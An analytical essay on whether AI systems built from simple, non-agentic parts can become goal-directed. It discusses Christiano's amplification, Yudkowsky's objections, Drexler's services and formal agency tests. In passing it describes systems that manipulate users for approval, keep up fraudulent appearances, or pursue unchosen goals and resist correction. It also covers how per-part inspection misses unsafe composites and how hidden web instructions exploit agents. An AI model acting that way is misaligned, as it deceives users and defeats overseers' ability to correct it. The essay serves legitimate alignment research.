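# What the brain analogy does and does not establish about composite AI systems

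## The argument from neurons and the AI systems it is applied to

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers hope to get powerful results safely by joining many small, harmless pieces, such as short calls to a language model, instead of building one large system with aims of its own. Critics can respond with the argument from neurons, an analogy with the brain. Brains pursue goals, but they consist of nerve cells that, on the usual view, pursue none. If a whole can pursue goals when none of its pieces do, then inspecting the pieces does not settle what the whole will do.

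In steps, the argument runs:

1. A single neuron is not an agent.
2. A brain is an agent, and it consists of neurons.
3. So some agents consist entirely of non-agents.
4. So an AI system that consists entirely of non-agents may be an agent or, in the stronger version, probably will be one.

Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3, which is an existence claim, so a single example proves it. If step 4 is worded with "may be", it requires little more, only that non-agentic parts do not guarantee a non-agentic whole. The dispute is over the move from "some" to "probably". With "probably will be", step 4 becomes a claim about how often systems of a given design turn out to be agents, which a single example cannot establish. Clocks and rivers also consist of non-agents, and they are not agents.

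### Agents, decomposition and per-step oversight

"Agent" has many definitions, but the one that suits this argument is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions for their effect on some goal. "Goal-directed" means the same thing. The system need not be conscious or contain an explicit representation of the goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of termites. It might be unreasonable to attribute the goal of building a mound to a single termite, yet an observer could predict the colony's behaviour very well by attributing that goal to the colony.

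An older example is the "paper machine" for chess that Alan Turing wrote about in 1948. A person follows written instructions that produce moves and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, need not know that the game is chess. An opponent outside the room still does best to assume that something inside is trying to win, even though the person inside, who is an agent, does not have that goal.

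Decomposition is the deliberate division of a task into smaller tasks for separate parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The top question splits into which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Cost splits again into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs. Construction splits into finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost, and working out how the proposed project differs. When separately run parts (model calls, tools or people) handle these pieces and a designed structure combines their answers, the result is a composite system.

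Per-step oversight is a way of training and supervising such parts. A judge rewards each step of the work on its own merits, so a construction estimate is rewarded for being careful. In the strict form, nothing that happens afterwards can change the reward, whether it is the system's final recommendation or the fate of the tram line. In outcome-based training, by contrast, the final result determines the reward, and training reinforces whatever helped to bring that result about, accurate or not. Evolution resembles outcome-based training because it keeps or discards whole organisms. This is the main reason to doubt that a brain is a fair comparison for a system under strict per-step oversight.

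Christiano and his co-authors consider it impractical to wait for outcomes, because fresh data on the long-term health of transit systems arrive with a ten-year delay. They also distrust quick substitutes such as users' reported satisfaction, because a system that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### The systems at issue

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put forward in 2016. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Asking it a question is therefore like asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies. If Hugh is asked which transit design is better, he may pass on questions about usefulness, cost and risk. The copy that receives the cost question passes on questions about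 construction and upkeep, and somewhere near the bottom of the chain a copy looks up the price of a comparable tram line. Nobody can build HCH. Christiano meant it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement.

The argument from neurons, in its original form, does not apply to HCH, because HCH's parts are people, and people are agents. A looser version does apply, because the Hugh who prices tram lines need not share whatever aim the whole tree might have, and he may not know what question is at the top.

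Iterated amplification turns the same idea into a training method. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a composite of a human expert $H$ and several copies of a model $X$. The expert receives a question $Q$ and poses a sub-question $Q_1$, which a copy of $X$ answers with $A_1$. After $k$ rounds, the expert writes a final answer $A$, and $X$ is trained to produce $A$ directly from $Q$. At the start, $X$ answers at random, so the expert is effectively working alone. Once $X$ has learned to answer simple questions, the expert can use its answers to tackle slightly harder ones, which $X$ then learns to answer too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme as repeatedly training a model $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, a human with access to $M$.

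If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the expert, but $X$ itself is a single network. Christiano and colleagues note that the procedure $X$ learns will generally not mirror the decomposition, which they call an artifact of training. The method therefore produces two candidates for agency. One is the composite, with its visible division of labour. The other is the trained network of artificial neurons, which looks rather more like a brain and whose parts no longer each answer only their own sub-question.

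Their experiments covered five toy problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. For example, to find where a permutation sends an item after $2k$ applications, the algorithm splits the problem into finding where the item goes after $k$ applications and then where that result goes after another $k$. Amplification learned all five problems, at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They note that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The results also provide no evidence about agency, since a program that finds shortest paths in a graph of 64 points has little room to pursue anything.

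Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a different design, in which advanced AI takes the form of many services instead of one general agent. A translation service, for example, maps an input text to an output text, and its task then ends. It might draw on vast knowledge of history or chemistry, but only to translate. Narrower services combine to form larger ones, and some of the narrower ones only coordinate the others. Drexler holds that such a system need not be a single agent, though his report lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a matter for further study.

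The most familiar composite systems today are pipelines of language-model calls. A pipeline that repairs software might use one call to read a bug report and draft a plan, another to write the change, an ordinary program to run the tests, and another call to read the failures and try again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model predicts words, but when it is coupled to an engineered runtime, the software that feeds it text and acts on its outputs, those outputs trigger interventions that enact goal-oriented behaviour. In the repair example, the behaviour is goal-oriented largely because failed tests lead to a new attempt.

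The same paper also gives a reason not to take the comparison with brains too far. In a brain, prediction happens within layers of feedback control calibrated by the consequences of action, whereas in a language-model agent, much of the control is outside the learned part and connected to it through a symbolic interface.

Researchers still disagree about when to treat such an assembly as one agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that designers may build group agency deliberately, or that it may emerge from markets in AI services and tools. It adds that if AI becomes more efficient by specialising, specialised systems will have to coordinate, and group agency may easily follow. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) identifies the possibility that several simpler systems inadvertently form a "super-agent" as a safety problem. *Just aware enough* (2026) warns that tests on single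 drones reveal little about a swarm, but also that treating every collection of AI components as a unified agent may obscure important differences. All three papers describe what may happen, which fits the weaker reading of step 4.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on composition

Neurons came up explicitly in a 2018 exchange about iterated amplification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published objections to Christiano's approach by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its researchers, interspersed with Christiano's replies. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an outline of the method, states the hope on which the approach rests. If the method is used to train each learned component of an AI, the whole should remain aligned with its user's interests, provided that any untrained components, such as search or logic, also preserve alignment. "Aligned" means, roughly, that a system tries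 to do what its user wants.

Yudkowsky began with a point he expected to be accepted. Aligned parts do not make an aligned whole without some further assumption. To show this, he borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined himself alone in a room, knowing no Chinese, with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules for handling them. He receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to send out correct answers. Searle concluded that since he would not understand Chinese in that room, no computer comes to understand it just by running the program.

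Yudkowsky reversed this argument by assuming that the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the man inside does not. If the man's lack of understanding can disappear when parts combine, so can alignment, unless some further premise prevents it. Yudkowsky added that the man is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders", meaning that what he likes to eat has no effect on what the room orders.

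Yudkowsky then applied the point to amplification. In an earlier conversation, he had pressed Christiano on what a large aggregate of small aligned agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, with nobody having any concept of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

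Philosophers had already considered a very similar case. In 1978 Ned Block imagined each person in China calling the numbers on a list whenever their own phone rang, with the lists arranged so that the pattern of calls matched the firing of neurons in someone's brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block mainly wanted to know whether the nation could be in pain while no citizen felt any. Whether the nation would have agency, in the predictive sense, is an easier question. If the calls controlled a body as well as the brain did, the same goals would predict that body's movements, regardless of what the nation felt.

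Yudkowsky worries that the Bureaucracy might contain no agent who understands which actions lead to which consequences. An agent's good intentions bear only on the consequences it understands, so without that understanding, the most obvious reason to expect aligned parts to form an aligned whole no longer applies. He asks the reader to imagine good and moral people trained to operate the elements of a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time). Their morality does not carry over to the machine. Letting them occasionally write a different symbol would not help, because they cannot tell whether the computation serves good or evil. He also asked how short-lived workers who can barely learn algebra could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, which is a challenge about capability more than about composition.

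Christiano answered that his case had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He wrote that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, that is, from processes in the system that push its outputs towards something other than what the user wants. His plan resembles a mathematical induction. It starts with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combines them in a way that makes them more capable and adds no problematic optimisation, and then repeats that step.

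This reply concedes the general point and moves the argument to the second step of the plan, about which Yudkowsky had a specific concern. An aggregate might grow large enough to run something like a genetic algorithm (a search by variation and selection) that maximises the approval of the people inside it. He expected that such a search would, by default, end up manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put everyone back where they started. He thought the disagreement was about how far one can decompose cognitive work, and he hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

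Under the LessWrong posting of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a commenter objected that of course there is pressure towards misalignment, since even ordinary human employers cannot rely on the people they hire. Christiano replied that his goal was to remove the pressure, that he did not claim to have done so, and that he was still struggling with a few pressures, which he named. He therefore has a useful account of what would have to go wrong and a research plan, but no demonstration that anyone can build the composite without it going wrong. Yudkowsky's Turing machine proves that alignment can fail to carry over from the parts to the composite, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens when designers are trying to prevent it.

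Christiano drew nearly this distinction in the same comments, about a related analogy. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but that is not humans' explicit goal, and Yudkowsky takes this as a warning about training AI. Christiano thought the case shows that the problem exists, but he was not convinced that it shows much about how hard the problem is. He pointed out that engineers would try to prevent such failures, whereas evolution involved no such effort at all.

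### Agency and alignment

The exchange conflates whether the whole is an agent with whether it is aligned. The two are easy to confuse because the arguments about both warn against inferring a property of the whole from its parts. Yudkowsky's Turing machine shows that a whole made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Brains show that a whole can be an agent even if its parts are not, but neither result proves the other.

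Either property can also occur without the other. A tree of Hughs that overlooks maintenance costs gives the city bad advice even if the tree has no goal. A composite could also be an aligned agent, whose goal is exactly what its users want. The remaining case, an agent with a goal that nobody chose, alarms people because such a system might work around attempts to correct it, while a merely faulty one would not.

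The argument from neurons is about agency, but Christiano's reply can be adapted to it. If trouble arises only under a specific pressure, then perhaps a goal does too, and the pressure would be a process that keeps or changes the parts according to what the whole achieves. On that view, the number of parts matters much less than the process that selected them. Christiano did not put it in these terms, and a critic can answer that a sufficiently capable system will have goals however its parts were selected.

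### A current version of the analogy

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to current AI pipelines. They argue that system-level agency can emerge from interactions between much simpler agents (language models with tools), humans and the environment. They also argue that developers who look only at single models will underestimate both what such systems can do and what could go wrong.

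Their standard for agency has three parts. The system must generate actions in the direction of some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat fails because it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. An autonomous car passes because it steers by an estimate of its own position, models what steering does, and adjusts to conditions. Drexler also uses an autonomous car to illustrate services, with planning, perception and guidance each serving other components. So at least one composite of services counts as an agent by a published definition. However, its designers intended it to reach a destination, and a goal that designers put in is less worrying than one that emerges without their intending it.

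Miehling and colleagues take several of their mechanisms from neuroscience. On one theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself, and its understanding of cause and effect develops from this simple process. They think a system of language models with tools could in principle develop such an understanding in a similar way, because it can run code, carry out experiments and compare the results with its predictions. They add that no current system is known to use this kind of layered prediction explicitly. The analogy therefore identifies a possible route to agency, but it is not evidence that existing systems have taken it.

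Their most concrete example has only two agents, one of which divides up a task and gives the other a sub-goal. Each agent alone chooses how to reach a goal it has been given, but the pair also sets a goal, and in that sense has more autonomy than either. As tasks grow more complex and more agents join, the chain of sub-goals lengthens, and the original human instruction constrains each new sub-goal less.

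The lengthening chain is a reasonable worry, but the pair is weak evidence of a new agent. A single model working alone also breaks its task into sub-goals, and giving one of them to a second model changes which model carries it out but doesn't obviously change the purpose of the work. If the human's instruction still predicts what the pair does, an observer gains nothing by crediting the pair with a goal of its own. Another problem is that Miehling and colleagues start from components that already have some agency and argue that the whole can have more, whereas step 3 starts from components that have none. They also say that this kind of emergence is not automatic and that designers must supply the properties it depends on. Their argument therefore supports "may" but not "probably", which has to be argued from how particular systems are built and trained.

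## What brains prove about wholes made of non-agents

People who infer that a system has no goals because its parts have none usually rely on an unstated rule: if no part of a whole is an agent, the whole is not an agent either. The rule has to refer to a particular division into pieces, since a brain minus one neuron is also a part of the brain and is surely still an agent. Write $A(x)$ for "$x$ is an agent". The rule is then that, for every whole $w$ and every division of it into pieces $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

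$$\neg A(p_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg A(p_n) \rightarrow \neg A(w).$$

A brain is an agent made of neurons that are not agents, so it refutes the rule that a whole made of non-agents cannot be an agent. That rule is about every whole, so the counterexample holds even though brains evolved and look nothing like a pipeline of language-model calls.

A narrower rule may still hold, namely that a whole is not an agent if none of its parts is an agent and a judge rewarded each part only for its own step. No judge ever rewarded neurons in this way, so brains are not a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be an agent that meets both conditions. Brains also do not refute the claim that wholes made of non-agents are usually not agents, because that claim allows exceptions.

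Some familiar safety arguments fail because they rely on the unrestricted rule, which is false. One is that a pipeline cannot be pursuing anything because each call in it reads a short text, returns a short text and remembers nothing. Another is that a language model cannot pursue anything over a long conversation because it only predicts the next word. A policy of approving components after testing each one alone relies on a similar rule, with "safe" in place of "not an agent".

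Other arguments do not assume that a whole made of non-agents cannot be an agent. Christiano's plan depends on the claim that each act of combining parts adds no problematic optimisation. Drexler's claim that a system of AI services need not be an agent is roughly that some such systems are not agents, so one agent made of neurons cannot refute it. The brain example also does not refute the argument that a whole acquires goals only through selection on the whole system. Any of these arguments may be wrong, but the fact that brains are made of neurons is not enough to show that.

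### Whether neurons are agents

The premise that a single neuron is not an agent has serious opponents, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who once accepted it. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) describes his earlier view, which he took from AI programming. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English questions divides the job among imaginary workers, such as evaluators and rememberers, then divides each worker's job among less clever workers, until those who remain need only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can then replace each of them, and the explanation no longer needs a little man in the head.

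Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, required much the same of any theory of the mind. He wrote in *The Agents of the Mind* that if the parts have thoughts or feelings of their own, we have only "gone around in a circle". Minsky called the mindless parts "agents", although they are non-agents by the predictive definition.

By 2008 Dennett thought he had stopped dividing the mind into simpler agents at least one step too early. A computer's circuits get power however well or badly they work, but he now believed that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the successful ones gain influence in their networks. He called neurons "highly competent agents in a life-or-death struggle", though he denied that they are conscious in any rich sense.

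The forum post *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* quotes Dennett on an experiment in which Mike Merzenich sutured a monkey's fingers together. The cortical areas representing the two fingers shrank, which freed cortex for other uses, but soon returned to roughly their old size after the sutures came out. Dennett asked why neurons should be so eager to take on other work. He answered that an idle neuron receives no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond), begins to lose its receptors for them, and eventually dies.

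The idea is older than Dennett's version. A. Harry Klopf based his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron* on the postulate that neurons "seek" excitation and "avoid" inhibition (preface, quoted in *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"*, 1983). He held that whole animals are maximisers because their neurons are. If he was right, a brain gets its agency from its parts and is not an exception to the rule.

The biologist Michael Levin extends the claim to cells in general. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) observe that biologists readily describe cells as copying DNA or sensing temperature without thinking that this commits them to saying cells have purposes. They propose grading agents by the scale of their goals, in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2020). A single cell's goals, such as keeping its internal conditions steady, are "roughly the size of one cell", while tissues,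 brains and swarms can have bigger ones. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) suggest measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system, even a single cell, searches through more possibilities than it could ever try.

A commenter on the forum post replied that neurons "don't aim for anything". The commenter thought the changes in the monkey's cortex were probably a kind of load balancing, and compared them to a red-black tree, a data structure whose branches stay roughly even in length. The program only repairs local violations of a few rules about which nodes are red and which are black, though to an observer the tree seems to be trying to even out its branches. Another commenter answered that bacteria seem to pursue a goal when they eat the better nutrients first, and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria.

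The suture experiment cannot settle this, since idle cortex would be expected to take on new work under either account. Under the predictive definition, a neuron is an agent if crediting it with a goal predicts more than describing when it fires and what it needs. A definition based on internal architecture, such as the one in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), may classify the same neuron differently.

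Brains show that an agent can be made of non-agents, whether or not neurons are agents. Brains also consist of molecules, and nothing in these arguments suggests that a water molecule has a goal. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, accept that biochemical, biophysical and bioelectrical events implement the abilities of cells. So if a neuron is an agent, it is itself an agent made of non-agents. Someone could avoid this conclusion only by holding that even atoms are agents. But then every language-model call would be an agent too, and the safety argument could no longer assume that the system's parts are non-agents.

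If neurons do have small goals, a brain is a poorer match for a system whose parts have none, which is a reason for caution about the probability claim. Even then, we couldn't reliably infer the whole's goals from those of its parts. In *Freedom Evolves* (2004), Dennett writes that no cell in your body "knows who you are, or cares", and that your interests have little or nothing to do with the cells' limited ones.

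### A chess program on logic gates

A computer that plays chess is a cleaner example, because nobody thinks its logic gates want anything. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Four of them can compute whether two bits differ, and two that feed into each other can store a bit. With enough NAND gates, an engineer can build circuits that add, compare and store data, which is all a simple chess program needs.

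Such a program scores a position $s$ with a formula $e(s)$, for instance by counting pieces. To look further ahead, it considers each of its own moves $m$ and each reply $r$ the opponent could make:

$$V_0(s) = e(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \max_m \min_r V_{d-1}(s_{m,r}),$$

where $s_{m,r}$ is the position after both moves and $d$ is the number of such exchanges it examines. It plays the move with the highest value, on the assumption that the opponent will answer as well as possible. The "max" and "min" are repeated comparisons of two numbers, the task that Dennett gave to his least clever workers.

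As with Turing's paper machine, an opponent does best to assume that the program is trying to win, and can expect to lose any undefended queen. The machine is therefore an agent by the predictive definition, but only when playing chess. Assuming a goal doesn't help predict a single logic gate, which would behave the same way in a payroll system.

A stricter definition of agency might exclude a fixed chess program, perhaps because it cannot adapt if the rules change, but the argument works with any program that does qualify. A general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can run any program, so if any program is an agent, some arrangement of gates and memory is an agent made of non-agents. Only someone who thinks no program could ever be an agent can reject this, and they would still have to explain how a brain can be an agent when its molecules are not.

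The same reasoning applies to systems built from language models. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) points out that one pass through a fixed-precision transformer (the usual kind of language model) is a bounded computation, whereas a language model with access to an external memory can in principle compute anything a computer can. The parts can be very simple. Suppose each call receives two bits and returns their NAND, while ordinary software carries the answers from one call to the next. With enough calls, the system could play chess, though extremely slowly, and a supervisor who read every call would see only correct one-bit answers.

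The existence claim is therefore easy to establish, because it concerns what parts can implement when somebody arranges them suitably, and almost any parts that can store and combine bits are enough. In the chess machine, a programmer who wanted it to win arranged the parts.

### What does not follow

Four further conclusions are tempting, and the existence claim supports none of them.

- Most wholes made of non-agents are agents. Even composites of neurons often are not. A retina has layers of nerve cells that turn light into signals for the optic nerve, and its responses follow from the light that reaches it, so a goal would add nothing to the prediction. A slice of cortex in a laboratory dish can go on firing for hours with nothing to act on. A critic may object that both are fragments of an agent, not finished systems. The objection does not apply to the image classifier in Antikythera's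 *Learning*, a network of artificial neurons that is complete when it can tell bananas from everything else. It reports a banana because the picture contains one, and not to bring anything about.

- A sufficiently capable whole must be an agent. One objection to Drexler's proposal is that his services, taken together, look generally intelligent and so should count as an agent. Brains do not license that "so". They are both capable and goal-directed, but a single kind of thing that has two properties does not show that one requires the other. There may be separate reasons to expect capable systems to develop goals, and those reasons would have to do the work.

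- The whole's goals will be of some particular kind, such as survival or power. If a programmer replaces $e(s)$ with $-e(s)$, the same gates play to lose. Knowing that a composite can have a goal tells an engineer nothing about which one it has, or whether it would resist correction.

- A designer might easily build an agent by accident. The chess programmer wrote the search for good moves on purpose. Brains did arise without a designer, but only through natural selection, and their existence does not show that anything similar happens when engineers join up model calls.

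A single example, whether a brain or a chess machine, cannot establish any of the four.

### Why inspecting the parts is not enough

The existence claim still matters in practice, because the chess machine made of model calls would pass any inspection that looked for agents among its separate parts. To certify that the whole is not an agent, we need a further premise about how the parts are connected, what they store or how they were trained.

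Software engineers have known for decades that parts that are safe on their own can likewise form an unsafe whole. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces this idea through research on features that work alone but clash when combined, and on faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. AI developers now face the same problem when one component reads untrusted web pages and another has permission to act, because instructions hidden on a page can do much more damage than in a system that only reads.

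Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the point to three items. There are two harmless capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, a forbidden one, $f$, and a single rule, that anyone who has both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can obtain $f$. If $\mathrm{cl}(X)$ is everything that someone who starts with $X$ can reach, then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

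For instance, $u_1$ might be reading medical records, $u_2$ posting to a public website, and $f$ publishing somebody's diagnosis. Spera acknowledges that the observation is old in logic and computer security. As a remedy, he offers a fast algorithm that computes the closure of the combined set, so it checks the whole rather than the parts. It works only if someone has already listed every relevant rule, which is hard to do when nobody knows which combinations are dangerous.

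Spera's paper also reports that in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. Most such dependencies are presumably harmless, like a travel itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking. The structure behind the counterexample is therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how common harmful cases are. Spera has a commercial interest, since he works for a company and a provisional patent covers his methods.

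Franco and Gershenson's proof shows even more clearly how little such results reveal about frequency. They define a family of senders and a family of receivers and number the members of each. A sender transmits its number and stops, and a receiver runs a dangerous program only if it receives its own number. Each agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match. No list of approved agents can therefore be right about every pair. A correct list would have to include every sender and receiver, because mismatched pairs are safe, but then it would also approve the matched pairs.

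With 100 senders and 100 receivers, there are 10,000 pairs, of which 100 (1%) are unsafe. With 1,000 of each, the rate falls to 0.1%. The proof holds in both cases.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that deciding whether a whole system will ever make a dangerous request can be PSPACE-complete, even when each agent is so simple that an inspector could check it completely against a small fixed table. PSPACE-complete means that the problem is as hard as any a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is a worst case, and they had to wire the agents together in a special way to produce it. A designer who wants a system that people can check can choose a simpler arrangement.

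## A formal test for when a composite is an agent

To certify a composite from its parts, an inspector needs to know more about each part than that it is not an agent. It helps to know whether the part would work differently if its outputs had different consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in those terms, as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that links what they observe to what they do) if their actions influenced the world differently.

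A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. Someone who considered only how well the rock stops the water might mistake it for one.

Kenton and colleagues make the idea precise with the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a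 mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start heading left. The experimenter can also test what the mouse is after by changing the setup so that whether it gets cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. Changes to the ice then stop affecting its choices, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

Under this test, what a composite system's parts are matters less. A neuron, a valve or a model call may be too simple to want anything, but the rule that turns its inputs into outputs may depend on what those outputs lead to.

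### From a detailed model to a coarse one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, extends this approach to groups. Its framework has two kinds of variable. Object variables represent things that happen, such as a move, a state or a reward. Each object variable $V$ has a mechanism variable $\tilde V$, which determines how $V$ depends on its direct causes, called its parents. In the software-repair pipeline, the code a call writes is an object variable, and its mechanism is the weights and standing instructions that determine how the call turns a plan into code. Mechanisms can depend on one another, as when a shop changes its pricing rule because a rival changed its own.

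The next ingredient is a utility function $\mathcal U$, which gives every outcome a number. Write $\tilde s$ for the setting of one mechanism and $\tilde c$ for the settings of all the others. The mechanism satisfies the best-response condition if, for every $\tilde c$, it takes a setting with

$$\tilde s \in \arg\max_{\tilde s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s',\tilde c}[\,\mathcal U\,],$$

that is, a setting that gives the highest expected utility in those circumstances. The words "for every $\tilde c$" exclude the rock, which is optimal for only one width of pipe.

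By itself, the condition is too easy to meet. If $\mathcal U$ is the same for all outcomes, every setting is a best response, so anything is an agent. Jørgensen and his co-authors therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must also behave differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A part that responds to something, however pointlessly, still passes with a constant utility. A claim that a composite is an agent is therefore informative only if it specifies a utility that would rule out some behaviour.

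The last ingredient is abstraction, which connects a detailed model of the parts to a coarse model in which a whole group may be one variable. One mapping, $\tau$, translates detailed values into coarse ones, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the coarse mechanisms. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,\tilde y\big) = \mathbb{P}_{\text{coarse}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(\tilde y)\big)$$

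for every intervention $\tilde y$ that $\omega$ translates, including no intervention. Someone who changes the detailed system and then describes the result coarsely must get the same probabilities as someone who makes the corresponding change in the coarse model. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of a coarse mechanism corresponds to something an experimenter could do to the detailed system. A composite then counts as a collective agent when its single variable in a valid coarse model is an agent.

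Two agents with the same goal do not necessarily form a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is stable, as is both choosing 1, because neither agent gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The abstraction therefore fails, because the detailed model with two agents allows two outcomes and the coarse model with one agent allows only one. It succeeds if each agent instead assumes that the other will adjust to its choice.

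### When fixed parts cannot form an agent

A part has an independent mechanism if its rule stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. Proposition 16 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* states that a variable in the coarse model is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The coarse model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The translation of values is injective for the variable's parents, which means that it never merges two different inputs into one.
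- Every part that the variable stands for has an independent mechanism.

The conclusion holds for any utility function and any standard of rationality. The proof starts from two arbitrary settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting corresponds to an intervention on the detailed system. The parts follow the same rules under both interventions, so they respond to any given input in the same way. No inputs have merged, so the coarse variable does too. Its policy never changes, so it is at most a trivial agent.

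Suppose one stage of a help desk answers English requests in English and French requests in French, but the coarse model records both as "a request". If the customers change from mostly English speakers to mostly French speakers, the typical answer to "a request" changes too. Because the coarse model merges the two inputs, the stage appears to have adapted, although its rule has not changed.

The proof also requires the coarse variable's parents to include whatever the parts read, a condition the proposition does not state. For example, a display might show which of two buttons gives a reward, and a part might follow a fixed rule of pressing the button shown. If the coarse model has no arrow from the display to the press, the press counts as a non-trivial agent, because it changes whenever someone resets the display to the other button, as a reward-seeking agent's choice would. The three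 stated conditions can still all hold in this model, since a variable with no parents has no inputs to merge. If the model includes the arrow, the press is only a fixed response to an input.

Even with that repair, the proposition applies only when the two models agree exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues give no version for a coarse model that is only roughly right, which is the most that anyone is likely to have for a real system. The proposition also excludes parts that someone has trained or selected, because training makes a part's rule depend on something else. Even if a part is rewarded only for its own step and the final result of the task never affects it, its rule depends on the judge's standards, so its mechanism is not independent.

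A part that is not an agent can still lack an independent mechanism. If an engineer resets a valve whenever demand for water changes, the valve's setting depends on demand, so its mechanism is not independent, though hardly anyone would call the valve an agent. The proposition requires independent mechanisms, which is much stricter than requiring non-agents, so it does not bring back the rule that a whole made of non-agents is never an agent, which brains refute. The paper presents the proposition as a first example of a theorem that rules out agency at a higher level, and leaves a fuller theory to future work.

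### The actor and the critic

Proposition 17 concerns a case in which a pair has a goal that neither member has. In actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward), a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. In the simplest version there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, 0 and 1. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. An accurate critic gives action $a$ the value

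$$q_a = r_0(1 - s_a) + r_1 s_a,$$

and the actor takes action 1 if $q_1 \ge q_0$, and action 0 otherwise.

Neither the actor nor the critic maximises reward. The critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$, where $R$ is the actual reward and $Y$ is the predicted reward for the action taken, so a critic that correctly predicts failure does as well as one that correctly predicts success. The actor's utility is $Y$, whether or not any reward follows.

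Suppose $s_0 = 0.2$ and $s_1 = 0.7$, with a reward much more likely in state 1 ($r_0 = 0.1$, $r_1 = 0.9$). The critic's values are $q_0 = 0.26$ and $q_1 = 0.66$, and the actor takes action 1. If we swap the two reward probabilities, the values become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor takes action 0. In both cases the pair takes the action with the higher chance of reward. Proposition 17 states that a coarse model containing only the action, the state and the reward is a strong abstraction of the full system, and that the action in it is a best response with reward as its utility. This model omits the critic and represents the pair as a single reward-maximiser.

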